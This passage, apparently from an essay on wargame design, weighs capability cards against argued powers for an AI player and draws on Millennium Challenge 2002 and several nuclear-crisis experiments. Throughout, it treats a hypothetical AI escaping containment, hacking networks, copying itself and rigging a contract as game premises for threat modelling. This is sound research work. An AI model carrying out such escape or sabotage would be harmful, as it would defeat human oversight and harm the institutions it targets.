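| Who knows of it? | The AI's players and the game master | Nobody until a team declares it | Probably only the AI's players and the game master | The owner and the organisers, until the owner uses it |
| Are unlisted actions allowed? | Yes, if the game master agrees | Yes, since there is no list | Not yet decided | Yes, but unlisted AI capabilities are not |

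Players in the REAIM game can combine the listed abilities in ways the designers never considered, but they can't add an ability to the list. A faction may order its botnet to jam a city's traffic system while its boats land in the harbour, even though no card mentions such a plan. It may not claim an AI that invents new biological products unless it holds level II of the manufacturing card, which covers synthetic biology. The Endgame also let players add new abilities, which left everyone unsure what would work.

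Hidden codes like those on REAIM's units would also solve a problem with secret tiers. If the AI in the proposed successor suddenly took control of an army, the human players could not tell whether it had unlocked that ability or the game master had invented it on the spot. The AI players could write down each ability when they unlock it, have the game master sign the note, and reveal the note when they first use the ability. The humans would still be surprised, but they could check afterwards that the AI had unlocked the ability and see how many turns they had to prevent its use.

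## The arguments for granting powers and the limits of designers' imagination

An AI player with written cards has only the powers the designer thought of, while one that declares its own powers, as in The Endgame, is limited to what the game master finds believable. The arguments for and against granted powers are mostly about which of these limits is worse.

### Why argument falls short

Suppose an AI player in a two-dice matrix game wants to break into the energy ministry's network. A fluent player who ends the debate two good reasons ahead succeeds 83.3% of the time, while a tired player with the same idea who ends it one reason behind succeeds 41.7% of the time. The AI system is equally capable in both games, but it succeeds twice as often in one because its player argues better.

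Powers granted through argument also depend on how credulous the people at the table are. People who expect AI to transform everything may accept an attack that a network engineer would dismiss, so the AI can be too strong in one session and too weak in another. A capability card may be just as inaccurate, but its error is the same in every session, so organisers can allow for it when they compare sessions.

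Designers of military games also have to help players who fall short of their roles. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla et al., 2004), a study by the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College, catalogues the ways professional wargames fail. One is giving players roles too far above their experience. A former ambassador can probably play the US president, but a junior naval officer would probably do it badly, because people tend to make decisions at the level they know. The suggested remedy is "synthetic experience", meaning that the game's information, options and structure help the player do the job competently.

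A capability card is a kind of synthetic experience that gives an expert hacker's skill to a player who has none. It doesn't supply judgement, so the player may still use a superhuman break-in on the wrong ministry. Designers can grant some planning ability through the order of play. For example, the AI player might see the human players' orders before choosing a move, or take back one move per game after learning its result. Both rules imitate a system that predicts people well without requiring the player to do so.

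### The list nobody can write

The main objection to a fixed deck of cards draws on a remark by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. He wrote that people, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to" them. The remark comes from "The Role of War Games and Exercises", his chapter in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the chapter at length.

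Schelling argued that games had several advantages over ordinary analysis, such as holding people's attention and letting officials try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously. But these advantages did not show that a careful analyst couldn't reach the same conclusions alone. His "impossibility theorem" was meant to show that an analyst can never list the moves that would not occur to him. In a game, other people can make those moves.

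A designer who writes a deck in advance is in the position of Schelling's analyst. If the AI player may use only the deck, its moves are again limited to what occurred to one person or a small team, and the human players might prepare only for those moves. If the deck covers hacking, persuasion and self-copying, for example, the ministry's players might buy better network security, require two signatures on contracts and watch for unusual server rentals. These measures would not help if the AI system paid a law firm to tie up the rival bidder in court.

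Schelling's argument also has a limit. A game pools the imaginations of the people present, so it can surprise each of them, but it can't produce a move that none of them would think of. This is a small problem when the opponent is a foreign government, since the players can include people who know how that government thinks. It is a bigger problem when the opponent is a superhuman AI, because the moves nobody thinks of may be the ones that matter most.

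Conversable Economist draws a different lesson from the passage, one that favours cards. A formal economic model also forces people to write down their assumptions and follow the consequences. A deck of cards does this for assumptions about AI, which stay hidden when an umpire relies on a private sense of what is plausible.

Assumptions built into a game can go unnoticed for years. In an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College recalls a student game that used a computer model to decide the results of air attacks. The players commanding Blue, the friendly side, kept complaining about the outcomes. The staff investigated and found that the model made Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night, because a programmer had written that part before night-vision equipment came into use.

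The players caught this error because they knew what aircraft could do. Writing a number on a capability card makes it easier to question, but a badly chosen one might still draw no informed complaints, because nobody has comparable experience of a superhuman AI.

### Predicting success without predicting the moves

An effect card seems to avoid Schelling's problem, because its author doesn't have to list any methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, provides the philosophical support for it. Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program, but a person who can't predict any of its moves can still be confident that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this idea "Vingean", after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not realistically portray characters much more intelligent than himself.

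By this reasoning, a designer can declare that the AI system gets into the ministry's network even if the designer does not know how. This could be useful for attacks that designers do not foresee, such as the kamikaze attacks that Admiral Nimitz said his college's games had missed. Suppose a game in the 1930s had included an effect card under which one attacking aircraft in four reached its target ship, whatever the defences. The players would have had to think about fire-fighting and spare carriers, even without foreseeing that pilots might crash deliberately.

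The chess comparison depends on conditions that a crisis game may not meet. People trust the program to win because they have seen it beat strong players many times, and because a normal chess game starts from a position that either side can win. Even a perfect player can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, or deliver checkmate with a lone king. Likewise, if the ministry keeps the only copy of the bids on paper in a locked room, an AI can't change them by hacking, however skilled it is. Whoever writes an effect card needs some reason to think the AI could achieve the effect, even without knowing how.

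The prediction is also about the final result. Being confident that the program will win doesn't justify predicting that it will capture the queen by move 12, since it may win another way. A card that gives the AI access to a particular network on a particular turn similarly predicts a specific step. The Vingean argument gives most support to a card that reads, "The AI gets what it wants", but that card would decide the game at the start.

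Designers therefore have to give up some of the argument's support to get a power that can be played. They can give up less by letting the AI player choose among several effects, because a more capable system should at least be better at finding whichever one is achievable. A card might offer a choice of access to the network, an ally inside the ministry or a large sum of money. The choice also makes it harder for the human players to rely on preparing for a single attack.

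### When the result repeats the assumption

Players on the defending side can object that an unexplained success by the AI player teaches them nothing. If a ministry loses control of its network by unspecified means, the players running its security can't identify the flaw they should have fixed. If they look for one during the game, the umpire may have nothing to tell them.

Rubel describes a similar fault in military games. Umpires often tell commanders that an attack failed without explaining why, because the umpires lack time or don't know themselves. The commanders then make poor decisions. The game itself has created their uncertainty, so it would be wrong to call it the "fog of war", the uncertainty that real commanders face. A real ministry would examine its logs and interview its staff after a break-in. An umpire can allow for this by deciding what an investigation finds, for instance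 that the intruder used a valid staff account, while leaving open how the AI system obtained it.

The objection goes too far, even when an effect card comes without an explanation. The card can still be used to test what happens after the defences fail. The ministry's players might discover that nobody keeps an independent copy of the bids, or that no official has authority to suspend the contract over a weekend. Both weaknesses matter regardless of how the intruder got in, though the card cannot help the ministry decide whether a firewall would have worked.

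The more serious worry is that the result merely restates the designer's belief. If a card guarantees the break-in, the AI system breaks in whether or not a real system could, so someone who thought there was a 30% chance that real systems could do it should still think so after the game. In an argued game, the result might carry a little information. Suppose expert umpires allow the break-in 60% of the time if real systems could manage it and 40% of the time if they could not. Seeing it succeed should then raise the 30% estimate to 39.1%.

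A game with the guaranteed break-in can still be useful if the organisers report the result as conditional on the break-in succeeding. Suppose that, over many sessions, an AI player with this card completes the four-step contract plan 19.8% of the time. That figure estimates how often the other three steps all succeed once the system is in. A reader who gives a real system a 30% chance of breaking in, an estimate the sessions can't inform, should put the whole plan's chance of success at about 6%.

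Readers may not do this calculation. In 1964, Schelling and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, Robert Levine and William Jones, debated the value of crisis games in internal papers, which RAND republished in 1991 (for background, see A Horse of Peas, *Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). A related post by A Horse of Peas (2007) summarises Levine's warning that many people will read a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if its wording allows them to. Weuve and colleagues similarly hold that wargames raise issues and do not supply lessons.

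### How a card can overstate the threat

Schelling's argument is about threats that designers leave out. Designers can also include threats that are too strong, often by omitting the obstacles that would slow an attack. For example, a break-in takes preparation, and stolen money has to pass through a bank that may freeze it. These obstacles are easy to forget when a card names only the effect.

The time an ability takes to use can change the result, even when the ability itself stays the same. Suppose the AI player has six turns to complete the contract plan and may retry failed steps at the usual odds, while a card guarantees the break-in. The AI player's chance of finishing in time is 65.3% if the break-in takes one turn, 44.7% if it takes two, and 19.8% if it takes three. A designer who doesn't specify how long the break-in takes has chosen one turn by default.

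Overstating the AI's powers can direct spending to the wrong preparations, although some designers may think it safer to prepare for an opponent that is too strong than for one that is too weak. If the AI always gets into the network instantly, the human players have no reason to spend anything on slowing it down. In a real case, a month's delay might give an auditor enough time to find the altered bids.

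A game can also make both mistakes at once. For example, its AI might be able to break into any computer within an hour but never try to hire a lawyer.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented dispute over granted and withheld powers comes from Millennium Challenge, a military exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002 to assess a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, over 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations, some with live forces and others through computer simulation. The scenario, set in 2007, pitted American forces (Blue) against a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf (Red).

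Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper of the US Marine Corps played the Red commander and later called the exercise "rigged". He also wrote a secret report for the organisers. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it.

Red struck first, with a combined sea, air and missile attack on the Blue fleet. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, compares two assessments of the damage, one by a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare and one by the control group, whose members acted as umpires. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and that several ships the officer had judged out of action were fully operational. According to Van Riper, they based the losses on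 the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

General William Kernan, head of Joint Forces Command, confirmed that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed the simulation for part of Red's success, in a press briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (Department of Defense, 2002). The live ships had to train in approved lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts to match. This put Blue's ships within sight of the shore, when the navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. The operators had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these had started attacking commercial traffic.

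Van Riper's report describes a related flaw in the simulation, which prevented one type of Blue missile from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and concluded that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. His correction doesn't account for the fleet's position, so it doesn't show how well Red would have done against ships in their normal formation.

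Both men may well be right. The simulation may have exaggerated what Red achieved, and the controllers still replaced the result with one that suited the schedule. They could have corrected the error by moving the ships to a realistic distance, turning on their defences and running the attack again. Instead, they decided afterwards how many ships Blue needed, so the exercise didn't show how vulnerable the fleet was.

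From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red's air-defence units were told to turn on their radars and absorb the expected Blue strikes, and the controllers were prepared to switch off any that survived. When Blue lacked the strength to capture four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's forces surrender on two of them. Van Riper thought this removed the "thinking and adaptive" enemy that the exercise needed.

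Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand. He said the controllers could not let Red hold up the landings with chemical weapons because real troops and aircraft were available only briefly, and the transport planes for just 36 hours. He also said that only two of the exercise's four main concepts were ready to go forward. But according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that controllers had constrained free play to give Blue the win.

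### What the exercise granted to Blue

The arguments about the fleet have drawn attention away from the powers Blue received. Red's staff had to document every capability they wanted, while Blue could use weapons still in development. One was a missile for shooting down ballistic missiles, and the navy did not expect its first 50 until 2008. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more missile-defence missiles than it could have had, even if those 50 had arrived a year early. He advised readers to draw "absolutely no conclusions" from the success of Blue's missile defence.

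Capability cards can produce this kind of overstatement. The designers assumed that a future weapon would work, which is reasonable in an exercise about the future, but nobody made Blue count its stock. An AI player with a "copy yourself" card and no limit on servers would have the same advantage.

Blue's deployment to the Gulf was similarly free of friction. Red asked to shoot down a transport aircraft, which might have delayed Blue's troops. The controllers refused because the computer processing the deployment had too little memory to stop and change the plan. Blue's troops therefore arrived on schedule partly because of this limit.

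One episode shows how granting a power in a game can seem to show that the power works. Blue's commander presented a planned raid on a terrorist group as a sign that "operational net assessment", a method of studying an enemy through a large shared database, was working. Van Riper reports that the information behind the plan had come directly from a cell in the control group. The controllers later reworked the operation to connect it to the database. Anyone who learned only that Blue had found its target would have credited the method being tested.

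The controllers also had trouble accepting methods they had not expected. They used a computer model to work out how Blue's attacks affected Red's communications. They assumed that when the main network failed, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Red instead relied on couriers, long-standing personal relationships and, at airfields, flashing lights. The controllers accepted that Red worked this way only after detailed briefings.

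Much like Red, an AI player represents an adversary that should surprise people, but its early victory would spoil the session for everyone else. A capability card gives the AI some protection from being overruled, but it would also protect any modelling error behind the power, as a rule guaranteeing Red's missile hits would have. If the AI wins early, the umpire could record the win as the result and announce that the rest of the session is a separate game with a stated handicap.

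Rubel similarly recommends that institutions that want honest games let some games end before meeting all their objectives and schedule others that continue from where those ended.

### Known ways for a wargame to go wrong

Weuve and colleagues define a wargame pathology as the reason a game fails to meet objectives that a game could have met. Others have used the idea. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Hanson proposes it as a rubric for creating and evaluating wargames, and designers describe their early struggles with cyber games in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021).

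Several of the faults apply directly to AI roles. In a game with a "pre-ordained outcome", playing to win breaks the design. For example, the organisers may need the AI to escape by lunchtime so that the crisis can be discussed in the afternoon. If the human players unexpectedly contain it, the organisers might give the AI a new power on the spot. It would be more honest to start with the AI already free and tell the players that the game is about responding to an escape.

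A scenario is "artificially constrained" if it omits realistic options without a reason related to its objectives. Whether a short deck has this fault depends on the question the game is meant to explore. A deck with only hacking cards is fine for a game about network security, but it would distort a game about whether governments could stop a hostile AI by any means.

Weuve and colleagues also warn that players who lose without knowing why get frustrated and may stop taking the game seriously. An AI with secret effect cards can easily cause this, particularly if the umpire reveals nothing afterwards. A review in which the AI player explains each card would help, and would let the human players dispute the assumptions behind it while they still remember their own reasoning. Downes-Martin, one of the paper's contributors, estimates that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is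 lost unless somebody records it immediately.

A surprising move can be misleading. A naval officer playing a computerised training game called NAVTAG kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second ones. He knew from the switch that missiles were on the way, so he turned on his radars and fired. This clever move exploited the program and had nothing to do with naval warfare. An AI player who finds that "any computer system" includes the umpire's laptop has likewise discovered a loophole in the game. Before treating an unexpected success as a new threat, analysts should check whether it would work outside the game's rules.

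Rubel's warning about the "hand wave" is the most relevant to capability cards. An umpire hand-waves by letting something happen without working out whether it could. Rubel accepts this for capabilities that don't yet exist, provided the umpires keep track of their assumptions and the analysts treat them honestly. Otherwise, senior officials who read the report may not realise that its findings depend on those assumptions.

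A written card records only part of what the umpire assumes. If an umpire lets a hacking card work on an isolated network, the log should note that the umpire also assumed a connection, along with any delay or cost the umpire chose to ignore. An analyst can then identify which human decisions those assumptions made irrelevant.

### Widening the list

Outside card writers can make a deck less dependent on the designer's imagination. Schelling's theorem is about a single person's list, and a fraud investigator will think of methods that an AI researcher wouldn't. Kernan said he brought in Van Riper for being controversial, and Red's couriers and signal lights suggest that this worked. But the rest of the exercise shows that recruiting an independent thinker achieves little if the organisers can set aside inconvenient ideas.

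The outsiders should work separately at first, so that one person's suggestions don't steer everyone else's. They also need a common standard of evidence. In Millennium Challenge, Red had to provide careful documentation while Blue could use weapons that did not exist. The people running an AI game could easily do the reverse, questioning every human defence and accepting every AI attack. Keeping the finished deck from the human players stops them from preparing only for what is in it.

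The designer could go further and give the AI player two blank cards, each good for one action that nothing in the deck covers. The player describes the action privately to the umpire, who sets the odds or asks a specialist. This frees the player from the listed actions, but it has the same weakness as argued powers, because somebody must still find the action believable. Van Riper had to brief the controllers in detail before they accepted how Red communicated, so the umpire should have more than a minute to listen and rule.

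Alternatively, a blank card could grant a limited, unexplained effect, such as one official's cooperation or a week's use of a server. That avoids the problem of belief, but the designer has to choose the effect's size. A few small unexplained effects might be enough to stop the human players from assuming they have seen every possible attack.

Sharing the AI role among many people, as The Treacherous Turn does on a small scale, increases the chance that somebody thinks of a given method. If each person independently has a 5% chance of thinking of it, the chance that at least one does is 22.6% with five people, 64.2% with 20 and 99.4% with 100. But people who have read the same books and articles tend to have the same ideas, so a varied group of 20 might do better than 100 specialists in one field.

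Adding people to a team doesn't help it find methods that no human would think of. If half of the methods open to a superhuman AI were of this kind, 100 people would find only 49.7% of all the methods on average, and a million could not find more than half. A larger team also takes longer to agree on a plan and is more likely to leak it.

These remedies address different parts of the problem, and a designer can combine them. Outside writers and a large AI team are best at finding methods that some human could have thought of. For methods that no human would think of, the designer can only specify an effect without explaining it, and must guess its strength. A designer who is unsure of the guess can run the game twice, with a weak and a strong version of the effect. If the human players' best response is the same in both, the guess matters less.

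## Experiments in which a capability was assigned to some players and not others

When a game is run twice, first with a weak power and then with a strong one, the players usually differ too, so if the second group does better, the cause may be the card or the people. Experimenters avoid this problem by running many games and choosing at random who receives the capability, so that differences between people tend to cancel out.

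Three research teams have given a capability to some players and not others in crises between fictional nuclear states. All the players acted for human governments, so the results are only indirectly relevant to AI players. The results do show how people use a power that the organisers have declared, and how they react when a rival may have one.

### A rival whose use of AI is known or unknown

In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes two tabletop exercises it ran in early 2023. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple escalated whatever the players did.

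CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its military, intelligence and foreign policy work. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures at six levels of severity. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the type or severity of the measures they chose. Purple then attacked an Orange airfield and naval base, and in the third round it launched a much larger attack, hitting Green's satellites and early-warning radars. The two groups still gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

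The groups did differ in their conventional response to the third-round attack. Players who knew little about Purple's AI retaliated significantly harder. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate" and wanted a stronger response to make up for what they didn't know.

Both groups in the CSIS exercise faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it. CSIS concludes that the level of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, but the design supports only the narrower claim that this difference in knowledge had no observable effect. Because no group faced a rival without AI, the exercise can't show whether AI makes a crisis more or less dangerous. CSIS suggests adding such a group in future, along with one whose rival has more AI.

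The sample was also too small to rule out anything but a very large effect. If the players split about evenly, each group had 14 or 15 people, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference as large as a choice made by half of one group and 95% of the other. The players discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

The significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if the intelligence estimate had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result 26.5% of the time.

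The result may still apply to wargames with AI players. If the deck of capability cards is kept secret, the human players are in the position of the uninformed group. They may act more aggressively because they don't know what the AI can do, even if the AI player never uses a card.

### A cyber weapon on a handout

The closest existing test of a capability card is the crisis game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). It involved 580 players in 115 teams, at venues including the US Naval War College, Stanford and a naval alumni event in Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State". A neighbour, "Other State", had stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In a second scenario, Other State invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

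The researchers gave some teams a cyber exploit, which let them attack the systems Other State uses to control its nuclear weapons. They gave some teams a vulnerability, which let Other State do the same to them. This produced four groups, which had both, only the exploit, only the vulnerability, or neither.

The handout for the exploit is an effect card. It gave the attack a "high probability of success" and stated that it "cuts off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks", without explaining how. It described the attack as fairly covert but possibly traceable in the long run, and said that nobody knew how long the access or the effect would last. Teams without the exploit received a handout stating that they had no access.

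| | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the assigned exploit, second scenario | 92% | 82% | None assigned | None assigned |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

In these games, only teams holding the exploit used nuclear weapons. These teams were also more inclined to plan attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, often combining the cyber attack with air strikes or special forces. Many players with a vulnerability said it made them more cautious because they doubted their own weapons would work, whereas some scholars had expected fear of a cyber attack to push states to use their nuclear weapons before they lost control of them.

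The exploit and vulnerability handouts used nearly identical wording about uncertainty, but players read them differently. They tended to trust the exploit to work, while some planned to patch the vulnerability even though, according to the handout, it was unclear how to do so. An AI player given a card with a "high probability of success" may plan as though the card can't fail. Human players who are told that the AI might have such a card may assume they can fix the problem.

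Some vulnerable teams took the worrying step of giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or of automating the launch, so that an attack on the central system could not disarm them. In a game with an AI player, that defence could backfire, because the AI might take over any decision the humans automate.

In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, and many made it central. They had a handout stating that they had no access, and nothing in their briefing described such a weapon. In a similar experiment with AI players, if a player without a hacking card can declare that it hacks, comparing it with a player that has the card will understate the card's effect.

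Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than they thought realistic, since a single attack could disable a country's nuclear forces only if their control systems were highly centralised and had few backups. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave, and they wanted to test that finding fairly. If even an exaggerated weapon had made no difference, they could have concluded that a weaker one wouldn't either. But since the exploit did seem to matter, the study doesn't show how much a realistic one would. An overpowered AI card can likewise show that a power doesn't matter, but it gives a poor estimate of how much a realistic version would.

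The game had no umpire to decide outcomes and no opposing team, so the exploit never succeeded or failed. The study measures what people plan to do with a power they believe they have. It can't show whether the plans would have worked, or whether a team would have lost confidence after a failed attack. The nuclear results also rest on only nine or ten teams, so the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance.

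*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article in the *Texas National Security Review*, still describes the field as having contradictory ideas about when cyber operations cause nuclear instability.

### Nuclear arsenals in SIGNAL

SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, uses fixed rules to determine the outcomes of players' actions. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that they replaced the umpire with these rules because an umpire's rulings can be biased and are hard to repeat exactly. Three players compete for territory and resources on a map of hexagons over five rounds. Each action is a card with a set cost and effect.

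In each round, the players lay action cards face down and place tokens on the map where they might act. The back of a card shows only whether it is nuclear, conventional or for building. Players can bluff by placing more tokens than they have cards. They then take turns revealing cards and carrying out the actions. A conventional attack can fail on a die roll, but a traditional nuclear weapon always destroys its main target.

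In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used the game to test whether extra types of nuclear weapon make nuclear use more likely. In 209 control games, two of the three players had ordinary high-yield weapons. In 216 treatment games, those two players also had a precise low-yield weapon, which destroys a single hexagon, and an electromagnetic weapon, which disables the buildings on a single hexagon. The third player had no nuclear weapons in either version but received more resources to compensate.

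The extra weapons made almost no difference to how often players used nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum's statistical model implies a rate of 72.7% in the control games and 73.1% in the treatment games. The estimate is imprecise, even with 425 games. Holding the control rate fixed, the data are compatible with a treatment rate from about 64% to about 81%.

The last round complicates the result because players know that nobody can retaliate afterwards. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, the gap between the two versions widened to about five percentage points but was still not statistically significant. Similarly, in an AI game with an announced finishing time, a cautious AI player may play every remaining card on the final turn, when the human players cannot respond.

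Reddie and Goldblum also gave people a similar choice in a survey, using written scenarios about a military base, a cyber attack and a nuclear threat. In the survey, the extra weapons did significantly increase the likelihood of nuclear use. Asking people how they would respond to an AI system's hacking ability might similarly give a different answer from letting them play against it.

Rates of nuclear use can differ much more between games than between players with and without a capability in the same game. Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games but in only 9% of the second scenarios that Schneider and colleagues ran. SIGNAL's designers deliberately built in no penalty for nuclear use, so that players would have to develop their own norms, and a nuclear attack costs about as much as other military actions. Schneider's players sat in a cabinet and often wrote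 that they wanted to avoid nuclear war at all costs. The two studies also recruited different people, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that an AI card tested in one game could have a very different effect in another.

In SIGNAL, both nuclear players always had the same arsenal, so the experiment compared games in which both had the extra weapons with games in which neither did. It therefore did not test the situation that matters most for an AI player, because the point of a capability card in an AI game is usually that only one side has it. Schneider and colleagues did give teams a one-sided advantage, but those teams had no opponent to use it against.

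### Whether players could use what they were given

SAS-139, a NATO research group on analytical wargaming, says an experiment is valid only if the players can use the capability under test. Otherwise, a result of "no effect" may mean only that they didn't understand the capability or never had a chance to use it.

Players may fail to use a card because they didn't read it properly, don't know which action to combine it with, or have nothing in the scenario to use it on. For example, a persuasion card may work only on officials nobody is playing, while participants play every official who matters. If an experimenter then finds that the card made no difference, the result reflects which roles were played rather than whether the capability is useful.

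SIGNAL's designers found in early tests that players needed time to experiment, so they added a tutorial and a practice round against temporary opponents. After the practice round, they reset the board and assigned players their real seats. Longer practice left less time for collecting data, but fewer players ruined their position with a poor first round. Some players still ignored the goals, provoked others for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random.

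In SIGNAL, the electromagnetic weapon accounted for just under 4% of nuclear use, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when countries use such weapons. Letchford and colleagues noticed that players also neglected the cyber attack, a non-nuclear card with a similar effect. Both cards disable buildings only temporarily, and players apparently didn't find that worth an action. They could probably use the weapon but saw no reason to, given the game's incentives.

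Schneider and colleagues come closer to meeting the condition, since most teams that had the exploit put it in their plans by the second scenario. In an online version of the game, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who took an identical survey. Discussing the scenario as a team may have helped the players. The CSIS players had no AI capability of their own, so the equivalent check would be whether they remembered their briefing on Purple's AI capability.

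An AI player should rehearse with its capability card before the first real turn. After the game, the organisers should record when the player used the card, when it could have but didn't, and why. An unused card can still matter if the human players were afraid of it, so the organisers should also ask them whether they were.

### Experiments that include AI

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that in a game judged by a language model, the AI role's success barely rose with the general ability of the model playing it. A designer therefore can't assume that using a more capable model will make the AI character stronger or reduce the need for granted powers.

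The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, held in Norway in November 2025 to find out whether people and AI could work together in military wargaming. The centre introduced AI into every aspect of the game at once, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one use. The experiment tested how to run a game with AI's help, not what happens when one character has a declared AI power.

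### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran the same scenario with an AI player who had a capability card and with one who did not, which would be the most direct comparison. Anyone who wants to try this can learn from the studies' designs.

The organisers could hand every AI player a sealed envelope, as Schneider and colleagues gave every team a handout. The envelope would contain a working card in a randomly chosen half of the games and a card that grants nothing in the rest. The human players would receive the same briefing in every game, so that any difference came from the power itself rather than from what they had heard about it.

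The organisers must also decide what an AI player without a card may do. If it can still argue for a break-in, the experiment compares a granted power with one the player has to argue for, and if the rules forbid the break-in, it compares having the power with not having it. Both comparisons are worth testing, but a mixture of the two would be hard to interpret. Since some teams invented their own cyber exploits, players seem likely to cause such a mixture unless the rules are clear.

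The umpire can also bias the results, because whoever honours the card knows which version of the game is being played. An umpire who thinks the card too strong might unintentionally make the AI's other actions harder. Fixed odds for the most likely actions would limit this, but they would also restrict what players can attempt. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, a commentary on AI and nuclear risk, argues that experimental games need not be rigid, since chess allows great creativity within strict rules. That is a fair defence of fixed rules for moves on a board, but it is weaker for an AI player, whose most interesting move may be one that the rules don't mention.

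The number of games needed depends on how much the card changes the AI player's chance of winning. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give 80% power at a 5% significance level. This means that they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If the AI wins a share p₁ of games without the card and p₂ with it, and p̄ is the average of the two, a standard formula for the number of games in each arm (each version of the experiment) is:

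n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For win rates of 50% and 80%, the formula gives 38.5, so the experiment needs about 39 games per arm, or 78 in total. With ten games per arm, it would detect that difference roughly 28% of the time. The table applies the formula to other differences. The last two rows are for the four-step plan to rig the data centre contract.

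| Win rate without the card | Win rate with the card | Games per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 39 |
| 50% | 65% | 170 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 11.6% | 48.2% (+2 on every step) | 24 |
| 11.6% | 19.8% (automatic success on one step) | 303 |

A card that guarantees one step of a plan is much harder to study than one that improves every step. The card's wording alone should raise the win rate somewhat, so it is more useful to compare the actual rise with the rise that the dice odds predict. If the card should raise the plan's chance of success from 11.6% to 19.8% but the AI player wins no more often than before, the human players may have found a way to compensate.

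Seventy-eight games is a lot for a facilitated format. Letchford and colleagues note that organisers almost never repeat a seminar wargame with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions. SIGNAL's board version took four hours, so 78 sessions with eight different players in each would require 312 hours and 624 people. SIGNAL's researchers could collect hundreds of games largely because the online version took only an hour.

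The sample-size formula counts games rather than players, because players at the same table influence one another. Recruiting 20 people for each session instead of eight would therefore not reduce the number of sessions needed. Each game would yield more information if the organisers recorded how many steps the AI completed and on which turn the humans detected it, as well as who won. A smaller sample might then be enough to show a difference.

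Language models could also play every role, which would make hundreds of games affordable, but people might respond to a card differently than the models do. Repeated runs of one model also vary less than games between different groups of people, so 500 runs could give a very precise answer about that model alone. A cheaper plan would be to use the models to find and rewrite cards that are never used or that always win, and save the 78 human games for a card whose effect is uncertain.

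## What facilitators and players report from games with an AI role

Nobody has run that experiment yet, so most evidence of how granted powers work in play comes from people who ran or played in games about dangerous AI. Their accounts need careful reading because a game's result depends on its premise, the umpire's rulings and the players' choices, and few accounts separate the three.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, runs an exercise in which one participant plays the AI. Two other well-documented games portray dangerous AI without an AI player. In Intelligence Rising, human teams develop the AI as a technology. In Robot Insurgency, a scenario from the research organisation RAND, the AI is part of the script.

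| | AI Futures exercise | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the AI? | One participant | Nobody | Nobody |
| What sets its abilities? | The AI 2027 timetable | The teams' research | The script |
| What sets its behaviour? | Dice for its values, then its player | Dice and the facilitator | The script |
| Who decides whether human plans work? | The facilitator | The facilitator and dice | Nobody |

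### How the AI Futures exercise empowers the AI

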